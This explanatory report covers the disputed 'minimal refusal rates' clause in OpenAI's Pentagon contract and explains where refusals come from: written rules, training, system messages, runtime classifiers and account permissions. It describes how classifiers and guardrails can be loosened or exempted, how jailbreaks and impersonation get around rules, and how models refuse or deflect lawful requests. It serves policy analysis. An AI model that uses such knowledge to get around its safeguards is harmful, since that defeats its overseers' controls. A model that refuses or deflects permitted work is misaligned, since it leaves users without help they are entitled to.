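# The Pentagon's request for an OpenAI model that refuses less

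## What was reported, and the background needed to follow it

In September 2026 two news outlets reported that the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, had asked OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for AI models that refuse military requests as rarely as possible. The Intercept published the story first, on 8 September, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. It relied on a contract document under which OpenAI was to supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The technology site TechRadar followed on 13 September with Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026). OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

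The Intercept obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request records from US federal agencies, and the government released them during the lawsuit. TechRadar's summary line wrongly attributes the story to "leaked Pentagon papers", and a Turkish article published the next day, Webrazzi's *Pentagon, OpenAI'dan talepleri mümkün olduğunca geri çevirmeyen bir yapay zeka modeli istedi* (2026), also says the documents leaked. A leaked document might not be genuine, but the government supplied these itself, so the remaining doubt is which version of the contract its officers took from the files.

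The refusal clause was a small part of a much larger release. A companion report published the same day, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit. All four companies had agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for the armed forces, in deals worth up to $200 million each, and all four contracts provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for its own uses of AI and briefings on its missions, and the companies would advise on its AI strategy and take part in simulated exercises. The hope was for "iterative refinement" of the models, so a request about how often a model refuses was one more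 instruction from a customer about a product still in development.

### Refusals and use restrictions

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, software that learns from huge numbers of books, articles and web pages and produces human-sounding replies to whatever a user types. The Intercept warned in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that developers optimise these models for coherence rather than a firm grasp of reality, so fluent answers can contain plain errors, called hallucinations.

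Developers also build in guardrails that make a model refuse certain requests, usually on grounds of safety. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, for reasons of safety or policy. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, replied, "I can’t provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes against specific enemy combatants." (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) A refusal comes at the moment of the request, and a user with full legal authority to make the request can still get one.

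A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model refuses. The rate is meaningful only if readers know what is in the set, because the same model might refuse almost no questions about shipping spare parts but most questions about choosing bombing targets.

A use restriction is a rule, in a contract or a company's policy, on what a customer may do with a model. It applies whether or not the model would refuse. For example, when OpenAI (2025) announced its first large Pentagon contract, it required every use to be consistent with its usage policies. The model may well give a good answer to someone who breaks such a rule, but any consequence comes later and from people, for instance if the company finds out and ends the contract.

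A model can therefore refuse a request that its user is permitted to make, or comply with one that is not permitted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes from the company's February 2026 deal for the military's classified networks, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". The law of war allows armed forces to attack enemy combatants, so the contract would permit an officer to make the airstrike request above. If the model on the network behaved like consumer ChatGPT, it would still refuse.

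Conversely, a model could carry out a request that breaks the contract. Language that the two sides added on 2 March 2026 prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data that the government buys on the open market. Suppose an analyst uploads a data broker's spreadsheet of phone locations and asks the model to group the phones by where they are at night. The request might not reveal that the owners are Americans or why the analyst wants to know. The model could easily group the phones, even though the analyst would be breaking the contract.

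So even a contract with the broadest permissions doesn't give the customer a model that will do everything the contract allows. Someone still has to change the model or the filters around it, and a clause about refusal rates is meant to bring about that change.

Public argument often confuses a model's refusals with a company's restrictions on how its technology is used. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, he was criticising Anthropic, which wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. That dispute was about use restrictions, although his words sound like a complaint about refusals.

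### How OpenAI came to work for the Pentagon

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and for years its rules seemed to exclude military customers. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI rewrote the page that month without announcing it, and The Intercept noticed that "military and warfare" had been removed. The new version still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

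OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the policy change as an attempt to create universal principles that are easy to remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy was meant to make discussions about such work possible.

It is hard to judge how much the old ban mattered, because OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would be enforced. Two outside experts nevertheless thought the rewrite was significant. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a rule about weapons still lets a company support military operations that do not involve developing weapons in the narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift from a clear prohibition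 to "flexibility and compliance with the law". OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified networks supports her reading, since its standard is lawfulness.

By December 2024 OpenAI had partnered with Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The partnership's first focus was defence against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the combined system could "detect, assess and respond" to potentially lethal ones in real time.

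The contract at the centre of the dispute came six months later. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a programme for public-sector customers, and announced the programme's first partnership, a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office and the under secretary for research and engineering are responsible for spreading advanced AI through the armed forces. The deal (hereafter "the prototype agreement") is legally an "other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules.

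OpenAI and the government described the contract's purpose differently. OpenAI's announcement focused on administrative operations and would not have led a reader to expect warfighting uses. Its examples were health care for service members' families, data on programmes and purchases, and cyber defence. The government's description, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, refers to prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) also mentions both frontline operations and back-office work.

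The $200 million figure is a ceiling. HigherGov lists the award's potential value as just under $2 million and shows its end date moving from June 2026 to June 2027.

Months before the disputed wording about refusals, OpenAI's announcement offered government customers "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. This line drew little notice at the time. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement how such a model would differ from the public one.

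### Where the military uses OpenAI's models

Most Pentagon staff who use an OpenAI model at work will do so through GenAI.mil, the department's internal website for AI tools. The site opened on 9 December 2025, offering only a version of Google's Gemini. Workers saw a pop-up on their screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI". One senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who cites earlier reporting by DefenseScoop. A memo from Hegseth then told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work.

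Use of GenAI.mil grew fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports one million unique users after two months. By the end of August 2026 the department counted 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the latest number, which dates from 24 September.

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people with knowledge of the discussions, who said that the decision had taken months and that the company had worried whether its employees would accept it. The difficulty was the Pentagon's condition that it could put the technology to "all lawful uses", which prevented OpenAI from imposing its own restrictions. OpenAI's *Bringing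 ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) uses the same phrase and promises safeguards in both the model and the platform. The company was giving up restrictions on use but keeping technical safeguards that might still lead a model to refuse.

The product, ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August 2026, about two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. It handles controlled unclassified information. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) defines this as sensitive government information that is not classified but needs specific safeguards. ChatGPT Mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud-security standard for some of that material. Engineers built it separately from the commercial service, and OpenAI does not train its public models on what military users type.

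In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, a former official describes the security testing that a model undergoes before it reaches the platform. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. This testing does not cover which questions the model will answer.

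The work is mostly paperwork. The Department of War's launch release lists planning, policy, logistics and administration, and an OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians might reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requirements. Officials from both organisations said in the same briefings that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI also had a practical reason, since ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power, and neither is dependable in battle. Few of these tasks would prompt a refusal like the one about airstrikes, though paperwork about explosives or ammunition conceivably could.

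On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic had failed that week. Anthropic had insisted on contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and moved to bar it from government work, but a federal judge overturned the designation in late August. Fortune (2026), citing a summary of a staff meeting, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on the afternoon of the deal that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", meaning the layers of technical safeguards around a model. He announced the agreement a few hours later.

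On 1 May the Pentagon named seven firms, including OpenAI and Google, whose AI it would use on classified networks. Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) quotes the purpose as being to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", and mentions that AI can shorten the time the military takes to identify and strike targets. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026 that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". These reports contain no comparable account of OpenAI's models, but the Anthropic example does mean that an officer on a classified network could realistically type a request like the one ChatGPT turned down.

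It is unclear which of these kinds of work the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals for. The disputed document refers to "national security problem sets", and The Intercept found nothing in the released paperwork that explained what those were.

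## The disputed clause and whether it was ever agreed

The disputed wording comes from P00003, the third numbered modification to OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon. It lists what OpenAI had to deliver, including "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". As The Intercept quotes it, the document defines OpenAI Mission Models as models that OpenAI has designed for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates".

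The refusal language is stricter than an ordinary instruction would have been because it is part of a definition. If the Pentagon had only asked OpenAI to reduce refusals, almost any improvement on the public ChatGPT would have been enough. OpenAI could not have completed the task with a model that often refused, because such a model would not meet the definition of a Mission Model.

The visible text is less clear about whether OpenAI had to build anything new. The task is to test, evaluate and refine Mission Models, which a company can do with models it already has. OpenAI had offered custom models for national security to government customers in June 2025, so the Pentagon's drafters may have been describing a product they thought OpenAI already offered.

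The clause gives no number for "minimal." It could mean a refusal rate as close to zero as engineers can manage, or one as low as possible while the model still declines a few uses that OpenAI insists on refusing. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines. He named three uses that the signed agreement rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. A model that declined only those three would almost never refuse a staff officer's question about fuel or ammunition, and OpenAI could fairly call its refusal rate minimal. A model with no safeguards would fit the wording just as well, and Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means something close to that.

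The clause also doesn't specify a set of requests for measuring the rate. To make it checkable, the two sides would have to agree on something like a list of 500 questions, of which the model may decline no more than five, and on who decides whether a vague answer counts as a refusal. "National security problem sets" could refer to such a list, but military staff also use "problem set" loosely for an area of concern, such as a smuggling route or a rival's missile forces, and the drafters didn't explain in the paperwork which sense they meant. The test data that the Pentagon could give the companies would be an obvious basis for measuring refusals, although The Intercept's account of the files doesn't connect the two.

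In a contract for finished goods, this vagueness would be a serious defect, because neither side could easily prove that the other had broken the terms. It is less strange in a prototype agreement, where the customer and the developer expect to work out details together. OpenAI's engineers would probably have learned what "minimal" meant by seeing which questions the model refused, asking officers which refusals hindered their work, and adjusting the model. Even the full, unredacted contract might therefore not show which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

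### The agreement around the clause

OpenAI's deal began in June 2025, although The Intercept dates all four companies' deals to July. The Pentagon included it in its daily list of new contracts on 16 June, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) covered the notice the same day. On 17 June, an official of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said more such deals were coming, according to DefenseScoop. The office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July and listed OpenAI's alongside them (CDAO, 2025), which is probably where the July date comes from.

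The agreement was also originally shorter than the two years The Intercept gives. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database page named after the award number, lists the extension to June 2027 that brought it to two years. The prototype agreement was therefore still running when the dispute over the clause became public in September 2026. This matters for the Pentagon's denial, which concerns only "active" contracts.

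The same page shows the award's potential value rising by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed to spend, about $2 million. The extra dollar would not pay for a custom model and may be a token sum that went with the extension. The public figures show no sign of payment for the Mission Models work, though the Pentagon could have funded it in some other way, including one it does not disclose.

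According to Poulson, OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government came from a different military contract, worth $3.5 million, for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command. The contract went almost unnoticed, which Poulson attributes partly to the rules for other transaction agreements, the legal form that the prototype agreement also takes. Agencies do not have to disclose these agreements on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. Another federal database did list them, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account.

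Even researchers who get into these databases will find dates and totals but very little about what the parties promised each other. Members of Congress have had the same difficulty. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complains that the Pentagon provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" about its May 2026 agreements for the classified networks. A Freedom of Information Act request was one of the few ways an outsider could seek the actual wording of a contract.

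The Mission Models task differs in kind from most of the other work described in the released files, because a company could not have supplied a Mission Model, as P00003 defines one, without deciding which refusals to keep. The general aim of the four agreements is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and many of the readable tasks involve exchanging information between the companies and the Pentagon. For example, the companies would run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they try to predict the dangers of their own coming models so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises. A company can exchange information in this way without changing how its model behaves.

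New versions of the contracts added deliverables. The government redacted the deliverables' descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the readable definition of Mission Models in P00003 is unusual.

The fourth modification, P00004, is dated 27 February 2026, three weeks after the signatures for P00003. It extended OpenAI's work to the classified networks and has OpenAI place its own engineers with military staff. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings" that include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. P00004 also has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight", which the released Google and xAI documents lack. The Intercept reports that the Mission Models task appears under the same heading as before, but the government redacted all the text below it. The task therefore remained in the contract after P00003,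 whatever the two sides had done with its definition.

### How the document became public

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final contract documents signed by both parties, and had told it to leave out drafts. None of the files the government released during the lawsuit was marked as a draft.

The text of P00003 contains the definition of Mission Models. A separate form, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept's article links to both files, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the contract paperwork on its website.

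The signatures are in one file and the refusal language is in another. The signed form is good evidence that the parties agreed to some version of P00003 on 6 February, but weaker evidence that they agreed to the version with the refusal language, since a draft and a final text of the same modification could easily carry the same number.

The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was in the final agreement, and the Justice Department attorney who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit replied that it was the signed and executed version. The outlet also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the attorney told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

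Trevor Tiedeman then got in touch. He is a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, and he worked on Donald Trump's reelection campaign before joining the Pentagon. He said in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. He suggested the document may have been a draft, but he was unsure what it was, why the Pentagon had released it, or why the department had reversed itself.

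Tiedeman promised a full account of how the Pentagon's records officers selected the document, how the department cleared it, and how its lawyers came to confirm it. When the outlet asked for the correct version of the contract, he said he would look into it, then stopped answering. His office should have been able to find the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted changes to the classified agreement in early March, he approached Tiedeman's superior, the under secretary for research and engineering.

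Days later the Justice Department attorney went further than the earlier withdrawal, stating that the released document "was not the final version of that document". The attorney added that the government would share the "correct document" later but had no "definitive timeline". Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, afterwards gave the department's official position that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

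The Intercept published its article on 8 September 2026. By early December neither the correct document nor Tiedeman's explanation appeared to have become public.

The Intercept sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024 over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT. The case is continuing, and The Intercept discloses it in both of its September articles. A reader might reasonably discount its commentary on OpenAI because of the suit, but the central evidence, the contract files, came from the government. The attorney's messages are known only through The Intercept's reporting. In the statements it quotes, however, OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute only what the document was and do not deny that the attorney first confirmed it.

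### What each denial covers

Evans gave the fuller of the two denials. He said that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft before OpenAI gave its comments, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the department then agreed to drop it from the text both sides signed. He said the released file "appears to be" that earlier draft, but he stated without qualification that OpenAI "has never agreed" to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. That statement is false if the company accepted the clause even for a few weeks.

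Evans also said that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the executed agreement does not contain it. That makes it hard to argue from the word "requiring" that the language might still have been agreed, even though a definition arguably requires nothing by itself.

Evans's account also supports the headline of The Intercept's story. If OpenAI rejected a proposal from the Pentagon, the Pentagon did ask for models with minimal refusal rates. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the request.

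The word "active" makes Bliss's statement narrower. The statement would be true if the phrase never got beyond a draft, but also if OpenAI signed the clause on 6 February and the two sides replaced it on 27 February or later. It does not confirm Evans's claim that OpenAI turned the wording down.

Bliss may have had an innocent reason for saying "active". OpenAI has had more than one contract with the Pentagon, as the Cyber Command deal shows, and a spokesperson might use the word to cover everything in force. The main agreement was also changing quickly. Axios reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to adjust their days-old deal after a backlash over surveillance, but had not formally signed the new language. A careful official would have good reason to speak only about the current text. The word is therefore weak evidence that an earlier version contained the clause,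 but it does mean that Bliss's statement does not support OpenAI's stronger claim.

The attorney's second statement lies between the two. "That document" most naturally means P00003, so the attorney seems to have told The Intercept that the parties signed a different version of the same modification. This is close to Evans's account, although the attorney, as quoted, did not mention a rejected proposal. The table compares the three statements with three possible histories of the clause.

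| What happened to the clause | Evans: OpenAI "has never agreed" to it | Justice Department attorney: "not the final version" | Bliss: in no "active" contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appeared only in a draft of P00003 | True | True | True |
| It was in the signed P00003, and a later change removed it | False | False, on the natural reading | True |
| It is still in force | False | False | False |

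Little evidence suggests that the clause is still in force. Its only support is the unchanged heading in P00004, and all three people would have to be wrong about a current contract that both parties can consult. The redaction beneath that heading even counts slightly against it, because the government had left the definition unredacted in P00003 and would have had less reason to hide the same sentence in P00004. But different officers may have redacted the two files, and one would expect more redaction in P00004 because it concerns classified networks.

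Even if the clause was only ever a draft, OpenAI may have objected to an open-ended promise and accepted a more limited one, a possibility the table does not cover. Evans and Bliss both deny a particular phrase. If the signed P00003 defined Mission Models as models "with refusal behavior appropriate to national security users", every denial in the table would be true, and OpenAI would still have agreed to supply a model that refuses less than the public one. It is hard to see what else would distinguish a Mission Model from an ordinary OpenAI model, although a developer could also specialise a model by giving it military vocabulary or better skills in a particular field.

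### A draft released by mistake, or a signed text

The evidence that OpenAI signed the clause looks substantial at first. The Intercept asked only for executed documents, and the Pentagon supplied the one containing the clause. The document has no draft mark, and a signed form refers to a modification with the same number. The government's attorney also confirmed it.

However, several of these points may rest on a single judgment by a records officer. An officer who believed the file was the executed P00003 would have released it in response to a request for final documents. An attorney who then asked the Pentagon about the file would probably have heard the same thing from the same people, in which case the confirmation adds no new evidence. The attorney could have confirmed it independently only by comparing the file with the signed original, and the speed of the withdrawal suggests that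 this had not happened.

The missing draft mark is also weak evidence. People negotiating contracts often exchange versions that aren't marked as drafts, and rely on the file name or the covering email to show that they are provisional. Once someone has saved such a version in the contract folder, a records officer could easily mistake it for the final one.

The signed form is harder to dismiss because it is evidence that OpenAI accepted a text called P00003, but it fits both accounts equally well. If Evans is right, the company signed the form after the Pentagon had removed the phrase, and the officers later attached the wrong text to the form.

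The attorney's withdrawal came after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, which looks suspicious. The company may have seen an embarrassing clause and asked the Pentagon to disown it, but it would have called the Pentagon just as quickly if it knew the released text was wrong. The attorney made a firmer statement several days later, which left time for someone at the Pentagon to check the file. An attorney also has little to gain from telling an opponent in a lawsuit that the government produced the wrong document, because the opponent then has reason to question everything else the government produced.

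It is unclear how many documents contain the refusal language. The Intercept's main article places the clause in P00003 and mentions no other document with it. Its companion article says that "two documents" indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, and that both the department and the company called them drafts. The second document is unlikely to be P00004, because the text under its Mission Models heading is unreadable. It is more likely to be another copy or version of P00003.

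A second copy could support either account. If the government released the same wording from two separate places in its files, a mistake becomes less plausible. But if an officer copied a whole folder of negotiating papers, a single mistake could have released both drafts.

Neither side has produced the signed text, which is the main reason to keep doubting the denials. The Pentagon promised to provide it and could presumably settle the dispute by releasing one page. OpenAI also has a copy but did not give The Intercept the full contract. It had defended the classified agreement in a blog post the day after signing it and has published extracts from that agreement, so it was evidently willing to publish contract language that helped its case.

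Ordinary procedures could also explain the delay. Government officers have to review each page for secrets before they release it, and they may consult OpenAI about confidential business information. The company may need the Pentagon's consent to publish parts of the contract. Requests for government records often take longer than three months, though that is a long time to spend on one definition.

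It is somewhat more likely that the Pentagon released a draft by mistake. That would require one clerical error and a hasty confirmation by an attorney who relied on others. If the clause was in the signed text, Evans made a flat and detailed false statement about a document that the government had promised to give to the reporter he was talking to. Companies do make false statements, and a spokesperson may not know everything the company's contract staff signed. But a lie would have been risky, and Evans could have avoided it by copying the Pentagon's cautious wording.

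The executed P00003 would settle the question, together with whatever pages OpenAI and the government had in front of them when they signed the form on 6 February. If those pages define Mission Models without the phrase, Evans is right. If they match the released file, OpenAI agreed to the clause, and it was probably in force at least until the two sides signed P00004 three weeks later.

An unredacted copy of P00004 would be less useful for this purpose. The phrase would probably be missing from it on either account, because Evans says it never reached a signed text, and Bliss's statement implies only that someone has since removed it. The copy would, however, show what the parties meant by Mission Models when they took OpenAI's technology onto the classified networks. The comments that Evans says OpenAI sent back on the draft would also be useful, since they should contain the company's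 reasons for objecting and any alternative wording it offered.

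## How a model comes to refuse, and where a developer can change that

Engineers who want a model to refuse less must first find out which part of the system produces the refusals. Any of several parts could have made consumer ChatGPT turn down the request for help prioritizing drone strike targets. OpenAI writes rules for how its models should behave and trains the models to follow them. It also adds instructions when it builds a model into a product, runs separate programs that check conversations as they happen, and decides which accounts may use which models. Changing an instruction takes minutes, while retraining a model takes weeks and requires OpenAI to test it again.

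### The written rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, first released in May 2024. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root rule during a conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change those. Customers who build products on a model can change developer-level defaults, and ordinary users can change many of the remaining defaults. For instance, a user can override a default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but can't get help building a bomb, because a root rule forbids it.

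The airstrike request probably also falls under a root rule, the one on dangerous information, which forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or that "could harm people or property". Even a lawful strike harms people, so an officer's legal authority doesn't exempt the request. When information has both legitimate and dangerous uses, OpenAI wants the model to give neutral facts and leave out "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". A ranked list of people to bomb looks very much like such an insight.

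Small differences in the request could change whether the model refuses. OpenAI lets the model translate, summarise, classify or format dangerous material that the user has supplied, as long as the model adds nothing dangerous of its own. An officer who pasted in a target list and asked for a table should therefore get one. It is less clear whether the model may rank the list, because ranking resembles classifying but would add a judgement that the original list lacked.

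OpenAI also publishes a short list of red lines for every deployment of its models. One is that nobody should use the models to facilitate acts of violence, and its examples include war crimes, genocide and torture. A lawful airstrike isn't obviously one of these. OpenAI could write rules for a military model that kept the red lines and relaxed the root rule on dangerous information, and could truthfully say that its basic commitments hadn't changed.

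OpenAI would have to write new rules, though, and could not simply instruct the existing model to make an exception. Until September 2025, OpenAI's top rules had the same authority as its system messages, the instructions the company sends to a model in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it then placed the root rules above those messages. The notes on the later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly cover teenage users and small clarifications, and mention no change to the rule on dangerous information.

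Changing the text is fairly easy. Any employee can propose an edit, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A private version for one customer might need fewer people's approval. When the rules are at fault, the model is doing what OpenAI intended, so one can find the problem by comparing the refusal with the published text. A military user who did this after the airstrike refusal would probably conclude that the model had not malfunctioned.

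### Training

A new rule has no effect on a model until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. In outline, engineers collect requests and have the model write replies. People, or another model trained to imitate human judgements, then score the replies. The engineers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the graders reward refusals whenever a request concerns killing people, the model will tend to refuse such requests even from users whose job is to plan attacks.

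What the model learns can differ from the rules. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can also teach the wrong lesson by accident, and no set of examples covers everything people ask. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Suppose it has learned to refuse whenever the words "airstrike" and "targets" occur together. It would pass a test made up of requests for help killing people that use both words, but it would also refuse a historian who asked how Allied planners chose airstrike targets in 1944.

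A trained refusal usually comes in the model's own words and mentions details of the request. ChatGPT's reply about airstrikes reads like one. Rewording the request may change the answer, which makes these refusals hard to predict. The customer can't retrain a model that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI has to produce a new version. It also has to repeat its tests, because changing one kind of reply can alter others.

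OpenAI used to train its models to either answer a request fully or refuse it outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works well for openly malicious requests but badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building a bomb, and a model with only those two options will get one of these cases wrong.

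With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method it calls safe completion. Training now focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the request seems innocent, and the model aims to be as helpful as it can within the safety limits. OpenAI added this style of reply to the Model Spec a month later. In response to the firework question, the model might explain ignition in general terms and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions, without giving the figure. In response to the airstrike request, it might explain how planners weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, without ranking anyone.

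An officer who needs the ranking would see that reply as a deflection. A contract that mentions only refusal rates wouldn't prevent such replies. OpenAI could train a model to give a partial answer to almost everything, and the Pentagon would then have a model that rarely refuses but still doesn't do the work.

OpenAI still used safe completion in 2026. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model whose system card dates from September, reports that Astra answered unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model that summer, and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's main addition in 2026 was to give different people different answers to the same request, partly through the layers around the model.

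### Instructions given at deployment

Before the user types anything, OpenAI can give the model a system message, and a customer that builds its own product can add a developer message. On GenAI.mil, such a message might state that every user is a member of the defence workforce with a verified account. Writing one takes minutes and doesn't require training the model, and the customer can write the developer message without asking OpenAI.

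Such a message can help because, as OpenAI points out, the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's intent or safeguards elsewhere. For example, a model may be less likely to refuse a question about how far shell fragments will travel if the message explains that the question comes from an ammunition-safety office.

For the airstrike request, the message would conflict with the root rule, which no instruction can override. It might even make a refusal more likely. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb when the question is just geometry, but refuse the same calculation when the user wants to buy enough explosives to fill it. An instruction explaining that the user is planning real airstrikes is evidence that the user has authority to ask, but also that somebody will die as a result.

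A system message that OpenAI writes after checking a customer's identity is much better evidence than a user's own claims, since anyone can type "I am an Air Force officer". OpenAI makes a similar point about its rule on political persuasion. If the model would tailor its arguments to anyone who asked to have their own mind changed, a manipulator could get round the rule by posing as the target. When instructions fail, the usual sign is that the model answers a question in one conversation and refuses it in the next.

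### Runtime classifiers

A runtime classifier is a separate program that checks requests or replies as they pass and can block them. The news report *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the ones OpenAI set up for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In Sol and Terra, a second classifier monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, and can pause a reply partway through. A separate reasoning model then reviews the reply and releases or withholds it.

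The user sees a stock notice, a reply that breaks off, or nothing. One of OpenAI's notices reads, "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk." The airstrike request involves no germs, chemicals or hacking, so these classifiers would probably let it through. But a classifier could block a chemical-defence officer's question about how a nerve agent spreads through a building, even if the model would have answered it.

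Whoever runs the service can adjust a classifier, for example by making it less sensitive or exempting certain accounts, without retraining the main model. OpenAI kept that power on the classified networks, as part of what it calls "full discretion" over its safety stack. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, consider runtime guardrails much easier to change or remove than a model's own behaviour. They attribute blank replies to runtime guardrails, and they got almost none when they put military questions to OpenAI's models, which suggests that the refusals came mainly from training.

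Classifiers still take a lot of work to maintain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests. Staff also reproduce the jailbreaks that outsiders report, fix the gaps and test again. Exempting one group of customers adds another thing to check, because an attacker who takes over an exempt account gets the exemption too.

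### Account permissions and monitoring

Some refusals happen before the model receives anything, because the account doesn't have permission to use the model that would answer. For example, OpenAI's models for cybersecurity staff need separate approval and provisioning, according to the company's *Changelog*. The user sees an error or doesn't find the model on the menu. An administrator can fix this quickly once OpenAI has approved the customer, although the vetting may take longer.

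Most monitoring happens after the model replies. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers. With GPT-5.6, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of a user's other conversations, then sometimes a review by staff, who can suspend the account. Since June 2026, a dashboard has also shown corporate customers which of their end users' requests OpenAI blocked, provided they label each request with a user identifier.

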